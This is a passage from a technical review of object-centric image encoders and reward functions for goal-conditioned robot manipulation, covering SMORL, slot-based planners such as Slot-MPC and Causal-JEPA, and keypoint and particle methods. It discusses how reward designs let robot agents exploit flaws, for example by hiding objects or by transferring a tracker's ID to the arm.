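| Agent pushes the red puck to (0.5, 0.4) | Red puck | 0.22 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Arm hides the red puck at its start | Arm | 2.12 | Not used | −1.50 |
| Arm hides the red puck, and SCALOR misreads the blue one's "what" as (1.2, 0.6) | Blue puck | 1.00 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

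In the first row, the blue puck is only 0.1 from the red puck's target, but this doesn't affect the reward because its "what" is 3.35 from the goal's. In the third row, the threshold stops the arm from being matched in place of the hidden puck. Without the threshold, the agent could hide the puck and earn reward by moving the arm to the target. In the last row, the blue puck wrongly passes the threshold, so the agent gets a reward of −0.10 although the red puck hasn't moved.

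The size of the penalty matters too. Zadaianchuk and colleagues used a penalty of 0.75 for scenes with one puck, so if the puck were 0.9 from its target in SCALOR's units, the agent would lose less by hiding it than by leaving it in view.

### SMORL against whole-scene rewards

Zadaianchuk and colleagues tested SMORL on a simulated Sawyer arm that pushes small pucks around a table. In the Push task, the pucks start at fixed positions in front of the arm, which has to push them to random targets. In Rearrange, the starting positions are random as well. The score is the average true distance between the pucks and their targets at the end of an episode, over five random seeds.

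The first experiment replaced SMORL's encoder with the true coordinates of the arm and pucks and a label for each object's identity, so matching was trivial. The baseline, SAC with hindsight relabelling, received the same coordinates as one long vector and had to bring all the objects to their goals together. The two methods performed similarly with two pucks. With three and four, SAC failed to rearrange any of them, while SMORL still could. Zadaianchuk and colleagues had used more than 500 runs to tune SAC for these tasks, so poor settings are unlikely to explain its failure.

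A goal that covers the whole scene can therefore be too hard to learn even when the state is perfect. But the experiment changed both the policy's architecture and the goals, so it doesn't separate the benefit of attention from the benefit of handling one object at a time.

The second experiment used images, with one or two pucks. On Push, SMORL did about as well as the better of RIG and Skew-Fit. On Rearrange, it clearly beat both. But its pucks ended much further from their targets than those moved by SAC, which was given the true coordinates. Training for a million steps on two-puck Rearrange narrowed the gap. SMORL was still improving at the end, whereas RIG had made no progress.

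Zadaianchuk and colleagues suspect that most of the remaining gap comes from SCALOR, which doesn't handle hidden objects properly and sometimes misses or misplaces visible ones. They suggest adding a memory to SMORL's policy, which has nothing like ROLL's LSTM.

The object-by-object code also transferred to a scene with fewer objects. An agent trained with two pucks and tested with one performed nearly as well as an agent trained with a single puck. The image experiments used at most two pucks, so the advantage with three and four pucks has been shown only for an agent given the true positions.

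### The puck's identity passes to the arm

SMORL's reward used SCALOR's tracking in its first version and appearance matching in its second. SCALOR gives each object it discovers an ID and keeps that ID from frame to frame. In training, the goal always concerns an object from the episode's first image, so the reward could follow that object's ID and compare its current "where" with the goal's. This method needs no threshold, and two pucks that look alike would still have different IDs.

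The agent learned to collect this reward without moving the puck. It held the arm exactly above the object until SCALOR assigned the object's ID to the arm, then moved the arm to the goal position. The reward rose as if the puck had moved there. In the example above, the red puck would still be at (0.1, 0.2), 0.5 from its target, but the reward would reach its maximum of 0.

Zadaianchuk and colleagues trace the failure to SCALOR's assumption that "two objects cannot coexist in the same position". Solid objects can't share a position in three dimensions, but they can in a camera image, where an arm above a puck occupies the same pixels. SCALOR's two stages suggest how the tracker switches from the puck to the arm. The tracker searches around the puck's last position and finds the arm there. The discovery stage might propose the arm as a separate object, but SCALOR rejects proposals that overlap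 with an object it is already tracking. When the arm moves away, the tracker follows it.

The same assumption helps in ordinary video by preventing SCALOR from finding the same object twice. SCALOR had trained on images from a random policy, which presumably seldom held the arm still over a puck and then carried the puck to a chosen spot. The learning agent did this repeatedly because doing so earned reward. A correlation test on the random policy's images could easily have missed the problem.

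Appearance matching closes this loophole because it identifies the object separately in each frame. While the arm covers the puck, the agent receives the penalty. When the arm moves off, its "what" is still far from the goal's and the puck is visible again where the agent left it, so the reward returns to −0.50.

### What appearance matching can still get wrong

The new rule depends on objects looking different from each other and the same over time. Zadaianchuk and colleagues checked this on 3,000 detections from scenes with three pucks. The "what" codes formed well-separated clusters for the pucks and the arm. The arm's cluster was the most spread out because the arm appears in many poses. But those images also came from a random policy, so they don't show how the codes behave in the scenes a trained agent seeks out.

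The rule would fail with two identical pucks. In each frame, it would treat the puck whose "what" is nearer the goal's as the goal object, so encoder noise could switch the reward between them while both stayed still. If the person doesn't mind which puck goes where, a finished arrangement would still be correct, but the reward would be erratic during learning.

Objects of different colours can also end up with the same code. In *Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels*, Haramati, Daniel and Tamar (2024) trained another encoder that describes a scene as a set of parts, and tested it on cubes in new colours. It mapped each new colour to the closest training colour, so brown became green and orange became yellow. Success on a three-cube task fell from 92% with the training colours to 55% with the new ones. They suggest that differences in shading sometimes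 gave a cube different colours in the goal and current images, and that two different cubes sometimes received the same colour. In this test the policy matched the cubes between images, but a reward based on the same codes would be subject to both errors.

Adjusting α reduces one error but increases the other. A lower threshold would reject the misread blue puck in the last row of the table, but it would also reject the red puck more often when a shadow or the arm's edge changes its appearance. The agent would then be penalized even though the red puck is in plain view.

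The penalty is still necessary. Haramati and colleagues' image-based reward also subtracts a fixed amount for any unmatched object, so that the agent can't gain by hiding blocks or pushing them off the table.

The rule also assumes that the encoder has separated the objects. Haramati and colleagues tried an encoder based on Slot Attention, which divides an image among a fixed number of vectors. The encoder often put two cubes into one vector, and the agent learned to push both cubes to the midpoint between their goals.

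### Objects that block each other

SMORL's reward for the red puck is the same whether the blue puck stays where it is or falls off the table. The agent can therefore learn to move one object without solving the rest of the scene, but it has no reason to protect a puck it has already placed. Zadaianchuk and colleagues assume that the sub-goals are independent, so that solving them in turn solves the whole task. The cycle at test time corrects occasional accidents because the agent returns to any puck that has moved out of place.

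Cycling can't help when a mistake is irreversible. Haramati and colleagues built a task with a corridor just wide enough for one cube, in which the goal image shows one cube at the back and another at the front. If the front cube goes in first, it blocks the other, and the arm can't pull it out because it can only push. Even with the true positions, SMORL did much worse on this task than an agent that learned from images and considered all the cubes together.

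*Self-supervised Reinforcement Learning with Independently Controllable Subgoals* (Zadaianchuk, Martius and Yang, 2021) was one response, and two of its three authors had also created SMORL. It keeps the single-object sub-goals but changes the reward and the order in which the agent attempts them. Its system, SRICS, first learns which objects can affect which others by training a network to predict each object's next position. For every pair of objects, the network has a switch that lets one influence the other. Training penalizes switches that are on, so a switch stays on only if it improves the predictions. Averaging the switches over the data gives a graph of influences, which typically runs from the agent's action to the arm and from the arm to each puck.

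The graph shows which objects the agent needs in order to move object i. These are the objects on a path from the action to i, and SRICS collects them in a set P_i. For a puck on an open table, P_i contains only the arm. The reward is

r = −‖s_i − g_i‖ + 0.25 · (sel_i − 1)

where s_i is the object's position and g_i its target. Until the object reaches its target, the selectivity sel_i is the distance that object i moved in the last step, divided by the total distance moved by all objects outside P_i, including i itself. If the red puck moves 4 cm and the blue one stays still, the selectivity is 1 and nothing is subtracted. If the blue puck also moves 1 cm, the selectivity is 4/5 and the reward falls by 0.05. The arm is in P_i, so its movement is free. Once the red puck is in place, the reward falls whenever another object outside P_i moves.

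At test time, SRICS starts with the objects furthest from the action in the graph and leaves the arm until last, because the arm has to move to push a puck but can move without displacing one.

SRICS left objects closer to their targets than SMORL did with three and four pucks, on a score that also counted the arm's position. The gap widened when a spring connected some of the objects and one of them couldn't move. With six objects of different shapes, sizes and masses, SRICS still made progress, while SMORL performed close to a random agent. SRICS performed worse when Zadaianchuk and colleagues removed the selectivity term or shuffled the order of the sub-goals.

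In all of these experiments, the agent received the objects' true positions. With images, SRICS would have to track every object from one frame to the next, since selectivity depends on how far each one moved. If the encoder mixed up two pucks, both would appear to move suddenly, and the agent would lose reward for movement that never happened.

The ordering doesn't solve the corridor either. SRICS orders objects by their distance from the action in the graph and breaks ties at random. Two cubes that the arm pushes directly are at the same distance, so the graph gives no reason to start with the one that belongs at the back. The goal image shows which one that is through the cubes' relative positions, but a sub-goal for a single object leaves those out.

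## Planning toward a goal with slot encoders

A planner can account for objects' relative positions, which SMORL's single-object sub-goals leave out, by comparing all the object codes in a predicted scene with all those in the goal image. Some recent planners do this with slots, a set of vectors that an encoder computes from the image, ideally one per object. Each slot holds both an object's position and its appearance, whereas SCALOR stores these in separate codes.

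### Slot Attention step by step

The planners below use Slot Attention, a procedure that Locatello and colleagues introduced in 2020. An image network first produces a grid of feature vectors h_1, …, h_L, one for each location in the image. Slot Attention then gathers them into N slots:

1. Each slot starts from its own vector. The starting vectors have to differ, because identical slots would receive identical updates and stay the same.
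2. Learned projections q and k give slot s_n a score at location l, equal to q(s_n) · k(h_l) / √D, where D is the length of a slot.
3. At each location, a softmax over the slots turns the N scores into weights a_{n,l} that sum to 1.
4. Each slot takes a weighted average of the features, u_n = Σ_l a_{n,l} v(h_l) / Σ_l a_{n,l}, where v is another learned projection.
5. A gated recurrent unit, a small network that controls how much of the old vector to keep, combines s_n with u_n. A second small network refines the result.
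6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat, typically two or three times for a new image.

Because the softmax in step 3 runs over the slots, one slot can gain weight at a location only if the others lose it. Researchers call this competition between slots. If three slots have scores of 3, 1 and 0 at a location that shows the red puck, their weights there are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The first slot takes in more of the puck's features than the others, which tends to raise its score at the puck's other locations in the next round.

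Training needs no labels. A decoder turns each slot separately into an image o_n and a mask m_n, and a softmax across slots makes the masks sum to 1 at every pixel. The reconstructed frame is Σ_n m_n · o_n, and the loss is its squared difference from the original. Other versions reconstruct the features of a pretrained encoder such as DINOv2 instead of the pixels. Decoding each slot separately seems to favour putting each object in its own slot, but neither loss requires it. A small puck again contributes little to the pixel loss, so the network may never give it a slot.

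### Pairing current slots with goal slots

Slots have no fixed order. They all share the same projections and update networks, so swapping two starting vectors swaps the two finished slots. Slot 2 may hold the puck in one image and the arm in another. In a video, the encoder can keep the order fairly stable by starting each frame from the previous frame's slots, but the goal image is a separate picture with no previous frame to start from.

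A planner therefore has to pair the slots before it can measure a distance. Both planners described below use Hungarian matching, a standard method for finding the one-to-one assignment with the lowest total cost. For predicted slots ŝ_1, …, ŝ_N and goal slots g_1, …, g_N, the assignment π* and the planning cost J are

π* = argmin_π Σ_n ‖ŝ_n − g_π(n)‖

J = Σ_n ‖ŝ_n − g_π*(n)‖²

In an invented example, each slot has two numbers, one for appearance and one for position:

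| Object | Predicted slot | Goal slot | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | Slot 1: (0, 0.2) | Slot 2: (0, 0.9) | 0.49 |
| Red puck | Slot 2: (2, 0.3) | Slot 3: (2, 0.6) | 0.09 |
| Blue puck | Slot 3: (3, 0.8) | Slot 1: (3, 0.8) | 0 |

The cost is 0.58. Comparing slot 1 with slot 1, slot 2 with slot 2 and so on would give 14.76, nearly all of it from comparing different objects.

The arm still accounts for 84% of the paired cost. A planner with little time would therefore align the arm first, as in the arm-and-puck example. Separate slots allow a planner to leave the arm out of the sum, but someone has to identify the arm's slot first. Both planners sum over all the slots.

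The pairing can also go wrong because it uses the whole vector. Suppose the red and blue pucks have nearly the same appearance code, 2.0 and 2.2, and the goal is for them to swap positions, with red moving from 0.2 to 0.8 and blue from 0.8 to 0.2. The correct pairing has a total squared distance of 0.72. Pairing each puck with the other's goal slot gives only 0.08, so the algorithm chooses that pairing and the task looks almost finished before anything has moved. SMORL avoids this error by matching on appearance alone.

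### Slot-MPC

*Slot-MPC* (Spieler, Villar-Corrales and Behnke, 2026) combines a slot encoder with a world model and a planner. The encoder, SAVi, learned from 9,000 recordings per environment of a robot moving at random, and produces four slots of 128 numbers each. A transformer then learned to predict the next slots from the earlier slots and the robot's actions. Its loss compares the predicted slots with the encoder's slots for the real next frame, and the frame redrawn from the predicted slots with the real frame.

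Most planners of this kind sample hundreds of action sequences and keep the cheapest. Slot-MPC adjusts a single sequence by gradient descent, which is possible because every step from the actions to J is differentiable. It updates the sequence three times by

a ← a − η∇J

where η is the step size. The robot carries out the first action and the planner starts again from the new image. The initial sequence comes from a policy trained to imitate expert demonstrations (200 for each Meta-World task and 1,800 for each task in robosuite, another robot simulator). The policy takes only the current slots as input, so it has no information about the goal image.

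The main comparison is with DINO-WM, which represents an image as 196 patch vectors from DINOv2 and learns to predict how they change. Its planner samples action sequences and scores them by comparing each predicted patch with the patch at the same place in the goal image, so the patches don't need to be matched first. The other baselines are Dreamer-v3, which learns from the simulator's reward, and goal-conditioned behaviour cloning, which imitates recorded actions given a goal. The table gives the percentage of 50 episodes that each method, including variants of Slot-MPC, solved.

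| Method | Press button | Pull lever | Stack blocks | Put nut on rod |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot-MPC | 64 | 52 | 42 | 22 |
| Imitation policy only, no planning | 64 | 52 | 36 | 18 |
| Gradient planning, no imitation policy | 32 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Sampling instead of gradients | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| One vector instead of slots | 62 | 48 | 20 | 4 |
| DINO-WM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dreamer-v3 | 64 | 56 | 30 | 0 |
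| Goal-conditioned cloning | 54 | 10 | 30 | 0 |

Slot-MPC did about as well as Dreamer-v3 on the two Meta-World tasks and better than every baseline on the other two tasks. But the slot distance contributed little to these results. The imitation policy alone solved as many Meta-World episodes as the full system. Planning toward the goal slots added three successes out of 50 in stacking and two in placing the nut. Without the policy, the planner had only the goal distance to guide it, and it solved some Meta-World episodes but none of the harder tasks.

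The gap between Slot-MPC and DINO-WM is also hard to interpret, because DINO-WM had no imitation policy to start from. When Slot-MPC planned by sampling, as DINO-WM does, it solved two episodes in each Meta-World task and none elsewhere, even though some of its samples came from its imitation policy.

Replacing the slots with a single vector halved the success rate on stacking and cut it to nearly zero on the nut task. This is the paper's best evidence for slots, but the replacement changed the policy, the world model and the distance all at once. The slot-based policy without planning already outperformed the complete single-vector system on both tasks, so better policy inputs probably account for much of the advantage.

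Spieler and colleagues also tried a cost function that compares the paired slots' masks instead of the slots themselves. It scored 58, 50, 30 and 10%, which is worse on every task than not planning. They explain that this cost favours the background and large objects over small ones.

Slot-MPC uses four slots of 128 numbers each, or 512 in total, about 99% fewer than the 75,264 in DINO-WM's patches. One planning step on Meta-World took 0.42 seconds, compared with 144 seconds for DINO-WM on the same graphics card. The smaller latent doesn't account for all of the speedup, because Slot-MPC took 4.2 seconds when it planned by sampling. Even that version tried only 64 sequences in each of five rounds, while DINO-WM ran with its default settings.

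DINO-WM's score of zero depends partly on the test. Spieler and colleagues ran whole episodes without readings of the robot's joints, whereas DINO-WM's usual test sets a goal 25 steps ahead. Under that test, DINO-WM solved 56% of button episodes and 10% of lever episodes, while Slot-MPC solved 80% and 86%, respectively. With goals 50 steps ahead, DINO-WM's button score fell to 28%. In one example, DINO-WM predicted that the robot would press the button, but the robot missed it to the right. The failure came from the prediction, so the example doesn't show whether the patch distance was sound.

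### Causal-JEPA

*Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner comparison of patches and slots because it starts from the same pretrained features as DINO-WM. Its slots come from VideoSAUR, an encoder that groups frozen DINOv2 features. A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, predicts encodings without reconstructing pixels.

The new part is how the world model trains. An object's next position usually follows from its last few, so a network can predict well by extrapolating each object separately, without learning what happens when they touch. Causal-JEPA makes this harder by hiding whole slots:

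1. The network receives the slots for three past frames, along with the actions and the agent's own position readings.
2. Training picks up to two of the four slots at random and hides them in every past frame except the earliest, which identifies the hidden object.
3. The network predicts the hidden slots and all the slots of the next frame. The loss is the squared error on both.

If the hidden slot holds the T-shaped block, the network has to infer the block's recent motion from the pusher and the actions. During planning, only the future is hidden.

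Nam and colleagues tested this on Push-T with goals 25 steps ahead. The planner sampled 300 action sequences, kept the best 30, drew new ones around them, and repeated this for 30 rounds. An episode counted as a success if the final position error was below 20 units, in a workspace about 450 units wide, and the angle error was below 20°.

DINO-WM solved 91.3% of episodes. Replacing its patches with slots, with the rest of its predictor unchanged, lowered success to 60.7%. A JEPA-style predictor on the same slots reached 76.0%, and hiding slots during training raised this to 88.7%.

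The three slot systems share one encoder and one goal distance, so the 28-point difference between the worst and the best of them comes from prediction. Planning reached 88.7% success with the slot distance and 91.3% with the patch distance, so the experiment doesn't show that slots measure progress better. It also tests only nearby goals, whereas Sakib and colleagues' planner failed on this task mainly with distant ones.

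With identical planner settings, Causal-JEPA used about 1% as many input numbers as DINO-WM and ran 50 episodes in 673 seconds, compared with 5,763 seconds for DINO-WM.

Nam and colleagues acknowledge that the slot encoder can limit "the performance ceiling". Another of their experiments, on a set of questions about videos of colliding objects called CLEVRER, suggests by how much. Their best model answered 89.4% correctly with VideoSAUR's slots and 83.9% with SAVi's. Hiding four slots improved accuracy by 6.6 points with VideoSAUR but reduced it by 4.0 with SAVi. For Push-T, they trained the encoder on a special set of recordings in which every object moves at random. Such recordings are easy to make in a simulator, but on a real table someone would have to move the objects.

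### Testing the same slots with Do-JEPA

A planner needs to predict what its actions will change. Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, tested whether a model learns this when slots are hidden during training, using Causal-JEPA's own frozen slots on Push-T. They ran the simulator forward twice from the same saved state, once with an action and once without, so any difference between the two futures was the action's effect. Do-JEPA trains a world model to predict that difference.

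The Do-JEPA paper compares its method with its own re-implementation of Causal-JEPA's training and with a control. The control was trained on the same simulated runs as Do-JEPA, but as ordinary examples, without comparing them. In the training images, a pattern in the border was strongly correlated with contact between the pusher and the block. The test reversed this correlation, so a model that relied on the pattern would do badly.

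| Training method | Error in block position (px) | Error in block's movement due to the action (px) | Score for detecting that the action moves the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding slots | 39.0 | 20.3 | 0.49 |
| Control | 24.9 | 16.8 | 0.67 |
| Do-JEPA | 27.2 | 17.9 | 0.69 |

The last column is the probability that the model predicts a larger effect for an action that moves the block than for one that doesn't, so 0.5 is chance. The model trained by hiding slots was at chance. In a single-seed run, the same kind of model trained without hiding slots did about as well, so the benefit Nam and colleagues found didn't appear here. The two results don't directly conflict, because the data differed and the border pattern was designed to mislead.

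The control beat Do-JEPA on both errors, so most of the improvement over hiding slots came from the extra data. Much of this improvement probably came from copies of each scene with a different border. In the one-seed run, these copies reduced the control's position error from 33.2 to 24.3 px.

Resani and Shi tested their slots before training any world model. A linear readout recovered the block's position to within 4.9 px and its angle to within 1.5°, so the slots contained the information the task needs. But changing the border pattern moved the slots 3.16 times as far as one step of physics did. If the goal image had a different border, the planning cost would include this shift. The shift would be harmless if it only added a constant to the cost, but if it pointed partly in the same direction as the block's movement, the lowest cost would no longer be at the right position. The test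 doesn't show which happens.

These are all measurements of prediction or of what the slots contain. Resani and Shi tested planning with LeWM, which encodes the whole image in one vector, and their results show that better prediction does not guarantee better planning. Fine-tuning LeWM with their loss reduced the error in predicted effects by 29% relative to the control, but planning success fell from the original model's 94% to 54%, while the control fell to 58%. A more restricted version of the fine-tuning preserved planning success without improving it.

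### Do agents need slots?

The 2023 evidence was already mixed. In *An Investigation into Pre-Training Object-Centric Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Yoon, Wu and colleagues (2023) compared pretrained slot encoders with encoders that give a single vector for the whole image and encoders that give one vector per image region. They built a two-dimensional world of simple shapes that slot encoders could separate, so that bad slots wouldn't distort the comparison. The agent, a red ball, had to reach a blue square, push it to a target area, or find the odd one out among several objects. A version of the reaching task used a simulated robot finger.

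Slots were clearly better in the odd-one-out tasks, which require comparing every object with every other, and came close to an agent given the true state. Encoders with one vector per region failed these tasks. On the others, slots were no better than the alternatives and sometimes worse. In the simplest task, reaching the blue square, every method except the pretrained single-vector encoders succeeded more than 80% of the time. The reward came from the environment and not from goal distance, so the study measures how useful slots are as input to a policy.

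Spieler and colleagues argue that single-scene encodings need much more varied training data than slots, because slots let a model reuse what it learns about one object in new arrangements. But Nam and colleagues found that slots alone made DINO-WM much worse, and that a better training method only brought it back to about its original level. Spieler and colleagues cite that result as a weakness of the rival system, although their own evidence for better control depends heavily on an imitation policy.

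Slot distance could plausibly work better than patch distance because a slot that holds the block in both images can change gradually as the block approaches its goal. A patch at the goal position doesn't match the goal image until the block arrives, as with the masked patches in Liu and Ding's test. But reconstruction only requires that the decoder can recover the block's position from the slot. It doesn't make the distance between two slots proportional to the distance between two positions, and a change in the block's apparent colour could affect the slot distance more than several centimetres of movement.

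The exact-simulator test that Sakib and colleagues used for DINOv2 would be the most direct check of the latent distance. Spieler and colleagues didn't run it, and the planning comparisons in *Causal-JEPA* don't include it. There is strong evidence that slots reduce computing time in planning, but the evidence that they improve prediction is mixed, and the accuracy of the distance is largely untested.

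### When slots and objects don't match

The designer chooses the number of slots before training. Both planners used four, and Nam and colleagues used seven for CLEVRER, where at most six objects are visible at once. In each case, this was the number of objects plus one slot for the background. With an extra cup on the table, the encoder would have too few slots.

With too few slots, two objects have to share one. Objects can also share a slot when there are enough, as the cubes did in Haramati and colleagues' test. A shared slot has the same drawbacks as a single vector for the whole scene.

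An encoder with too many slots can split one object, such as a block, across two of them without raising the reconstruction loss. If the block is split the same way in the current and goal images, its error probably counts twice. If it's split in only one of them, one half has no counterpart, and the pairing matches it with something else, perhaps the background. This adds latent distance that moving the block can't remove. The planner might even reduce the distance by moving the arm to a position that changes how the encoder divides the scene.

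Hidden objects cause a similar mismatch. If the arm covers the puck in the goal image, no goal slot shows the puck, but the one-to-one pairing still matches the puck's slot in the current image to some other goal slot. J has no threshold like SMORL's to detect this case.

Even when the encoder separates the scene perfectly, the cost includes the slots for the arm and background. In Slot-MPC's stacking scenes, the four slots hold the background, the gripper and the two cubes, so half of the terms in J describe things the person didn't ask to have moved. Nam and colleagues add another term to their planning cost, apparently for the pusher's position readings, which gives the pusher even more weight.

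Slot-MPC's failures on Meta-World may partly reflect this. Spieler and colleagues report that the arm often came visually close to the goal but didn't push the button all the way in, or slipped off the lever. At that point the arm's slot nearly matches its goal, and the rest of the button's travel changes few pixels, so little cost is left to reduce. Leaving the arm's slot out of J would give the button more weight, but, as with ROLL's object-only reward, the cost would barely change until the arm made contact.

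## Keypoints and particles

A keypoint is an image coordinate that a network places on an object or a part of one. Unlike a slot, which mixes appearance with position, a keypoint contains only position, so the distance between two keypoints is a distance in the image. The remaining difficulty is determining which things in the scene get a keypoint.

### Transporter

Kulkarni, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Learning of Object Keypoints for Perception and Control*, trained a network called Transporter to find keypoints in video without labels. It takes two frames, between 1 and 20 frames apart, and learns to redraw one (the target, x_t) from the other (the source, x_s):

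1. A convolutional network Φ turns each frame into a grid of feature vectors.
2. A second network outputs K coordinates for each frame. These are the keypoints.
3. Each set of keypoints becomes a heatmap H, with values near 1 around each keypoint and near 0 elsewhere.
4. Transporter combines the two feature grids into one.
5. A third network redraws the target frame from the combined grid. The loss is the squared pixel error.

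The fourth step uses this formula:

Φ̂ = (1 − H_s) · (1 − H_t) · Φ(x_s) + H_t · Φ(x_t)

The left-hand term keeps the source frame's features except around the keypoints of either frame. The right-hand term pastes in the target frame's features around the target's keypoints. The third network then has to fill in the missing features at the old position and clean up the pasted ones at the new position.

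Suppose K is 1 and a puck moves from left to right between the frames. If the keypoint follows the puck, the model copies the puck's features to the right and only has to fill in the table on the left. If the keypoint sits on a corner of the table, the model copies features that the source frame already had, so the puck appears in its old place and the pixels are wrong at both positions. Training therefore pushes keypoints onto whatever differs between the frames.

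On images of a Sawyer arm and some toys, the keypoints landed on the arm's joints and the centres of the toys, so a distance over all of them would depend partly on the arm's pose. Kulkarni and colleagues set the number of keypoints, K, to the largest number of moving things in each environment. With a smaller K, the pixel loss would probably favour the arm over a small object, because the arm moves more than anything else.

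An object that never moves in the training video may get no keypoint. If a robot moving at random never opens a drawer, a keypoint on the drawer doesn't improve the reconstruction. The latent distance could then be the same whether the goal image shows the drawer open or closed, as when a code omits the puck. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in video games, where random play doesn't provide enough training data if new objects appear later in the game. Transporter also can't handle a moving background, so it needs a fixed camera, as ROLL does.

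One advantage over slots is that each keypoint is a fixed output of the network and usually follows the same thing from frame to frame. A reward can therefore compare keypoint 3 in the current image with keypoint 3 in the goal image without first matching keypoints between the images. When Kulkarni and colleagues tested tracking over as many as 200 frames, Transporter beat two earlier methods in three of four environments and was roughly level with the better one in the fourth, the game Ms. Pac-Man.

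### Early keypoint rewards

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning by Watching*, used Transporter's keypoints as a reward for copying a single human video. An image-translation network first redrew each frame with a robot arm in place of the human one. Transporter then extracted keypoints from the translated frames. If z_t holds the keypoints of the current image and z_p those of demonstration frame p, the reward is a weighted sum of two terms:

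r₁ = −min_p ‖z_t − z_p‖

r₂ = −min_q ‖(z_{t+1} − z_t) − (z_{q+1} − z_q)‖

The first term, r₁, compares the current keypoints with the nearest frame of the demonstration, and the second, r₂, compares their latest movement with the nearest demonstrated movement. Neither term depends on the robot's progress through the demonstration. A robot that stays in the opening pose keeps r₁ near 0, and if the demonstration includes a pause, r₂ is near 0 as well.

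The success rates suggest that this seldom happened. In ten simulated test episodes per task, the robot pushed a puck to its target ten times, slid one to a target beyond its reach eight times, closed a drawer eight times and moved a cup under a coffee machine seven times. A baseline whose reward came from a classifier trained on 35 robot videos to recognize the finished task succeeded ten, three, seven and five times on the same tasks, in that order.

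The keypoints covered both the arm and the object, but the object and target always started in the same places. An arm that retraces the demonstration will then usually move the object correctly too, as in Sakib and colleagues' test with recorded frames, so the results don't show whether the reward would work if the object started somewhere else.

*Representation Matters* (Wulfmeier, Byravan and colleagues at DeepMind, 2020) compared Transporter with simpler and more complex encoders on a simulated arm that had to lift, stack or push blocks. The simplest was a colour mask, which takes a hand-picked range of hues, such as the green block's, and gives the average position of the pixels in that range as two numbers. The others included a β-VAE and MONet, which divides the image into object masks and encodes each one.

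They used each encoder's output in two ways. As the agent's input, the full versions of Transporter, MONet and the β-VAE often did nearly as well as the simulator's own state. The encoders differed more when they supplied rewards for practice tasks. For each number z_i in the encoding, the agent had one task to make it as large as possible and another to make it as small as possible:

r_max = (z_i − min z_i) / (max z_i − min z_i) and r_min = 1 − r_max

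One such task might be to move the green block as far left in the picture as possible. Tasks from Transporter and MONet helped the agent learn, and so did colour masks when the encoding had only two numbers. Tasks from a β-VAE that mixed several properties into each number worked worse, since changing one of those numbers may require changing several objects at once.

These practice rewards aren't distances to a goal image, and the reward for the final task came from the simulator. Wulfmeier and colleagues also picked the colour ranges by hand and, for the smaller versions, selected the keypoints that mattered to the task. A colour mask is much simpler than Transporter, and it was a reasonable alternative here because the blocks had distinct colours.

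The training data also helped Transporter. An agent that had already learned the tasks recorded the data, so the green block moved often. The arm rarely touched the yellow block, but Wulfmeier and colleagues seem to have paired frames from different episodes. If the yellow block starts each episode in a new place, its position changes between the paired frames, and Transporter can assign it a keypoint even if the arm never touches it.

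### Deep Latent Particles

Deep Latent Particles (DLP), which Daniel and Tamar introduced in 2022, extends a keypoint into a particle by adding a description of what is there. In the version that Haramati and colleagues used, each particle has these attributes:

- Position is the keypoint's x and y coordinates in the image.
- Size is the width and height of a box around it.
- Depth determines which particle is in front when two overlap.
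- Transparency controls how visible the particle is.
- Appearance is a short vector that describes what the box contains.

The encoder finds each particle's position, cuts out a small region around it and encodes the region's appearance. The decoder draws each particle separately and places the results on a background, which has its own vector. Training uses the variational objective described for the β-VAE, adapted to a set of particles.

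DLP reconstructs single images, so an object can get a particle without moving during a recording. The object must still vary across the training set, because the background decoder could draw an object that is always in the same place. Haramati and colleagues restricted the background vector to one number so that it couldn't hold the changing positions of the cubes or the arm.

The encoder was trained on 600,000 images of a robot moving at random. It describes each image with 24 particles of ten numbers each, four of them for appearance. Unneeded particles become transparent. With Slot Attention, the problem had been two cubes sharing a slot. The paper attributes avoiding this to the large number of particles and the short appearance vector.

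Like slots, particles have no fixed order, so a reward has to pair them first.

### The Chamfer reward

Haramati and colleagues based their reward on the Chamfer distance, a standard way to compare two sets of points. It matches each point to the nearest one in the other set and averages the distances in both directions. Like SMORL's reward, their version matches by appearance and measures distance by position.

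Let X be the current image's particles and Y the goal image's. X_j is the set of current particles whose appearance is closest to that of goal particle y_j, and Y_i is the set of goal particles whose appearance is closest to that of x_i. Writing p(·) for a particle's position, the distance is

D(X, Y) = (1/n_Y) Σ_j [1/(|X_j| + ε)] Σ_{x∈X_j} ‖p(x) − p(y_j)‖₁ + (1/n_X) Σ_i [1/(|Y_i| + ε)] Σ_{y∈Y_i} ‖p(y) − p(x_i)‖₁

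Here n_Y is the number of goal particles with at least one match, n_X is the corresponding number of current particles, and ε is a small constant. The distance ‖·‖₁ adds the horizontal and vertical errors. The reward is −D, averaged over two cameras.

This invented example has one camera and two cubes, one red and one blue, with one particle each. In the goal image, the red cube is at (0.5, 0.5) and the blue cube is next to it at (0.6, 0.5). Both cubes stay at height 0.5, so the table gives only their horizontal positions. It also omits ε and any penalty for unmatched particles.

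| Situation | Red at | Blue at | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.60 |
| Red cube in place | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.30 |
| Red cube in place, blue cube hidden | 0.5 | Not visible | −0.05 |
| Cubes in each other's places | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.20 |
| Both cubes in place | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |

At the start, each cube is 0.3 from its goal, so each half of D is (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3 and D is 0.6. In the fourth row, each cube is at the other's goal. A distance that matched particles by position would be 0, as if the task were complete, but matching by appearance gives each cube an error of 0.1.

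In the third row, the only current particle is the red one, so the first half of D is 0. In the second half, both goal particles match the red cube, because the blue one has nothing else to match. The average of 0 and 0.1 is 0.05, so the agent has raised its reward from −0.30 to −0.05 by hiding the blue cube.

Haramati and colleagues prevent this with a penalty for unmatched objects. A particle counts as unmatched if the closest one differs from it in appearance by more than a threshold C. In the example, the penalty must exceed 0.25 to make hiding the blue cube worse than leaving it in view.

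The divisions by |X_j| and |Y_i| partly correct for objects that have several particles. If the red cube has two particles in the current image and one in the goal image, the first half of D averages the two, so red and blue still count equally. But if the red cube has two particles in both images and they pair off one to one, red accounts for two of the three terms in each half. A cube's weight can therefore change between frames if the encoder splits it into a different number of particles.

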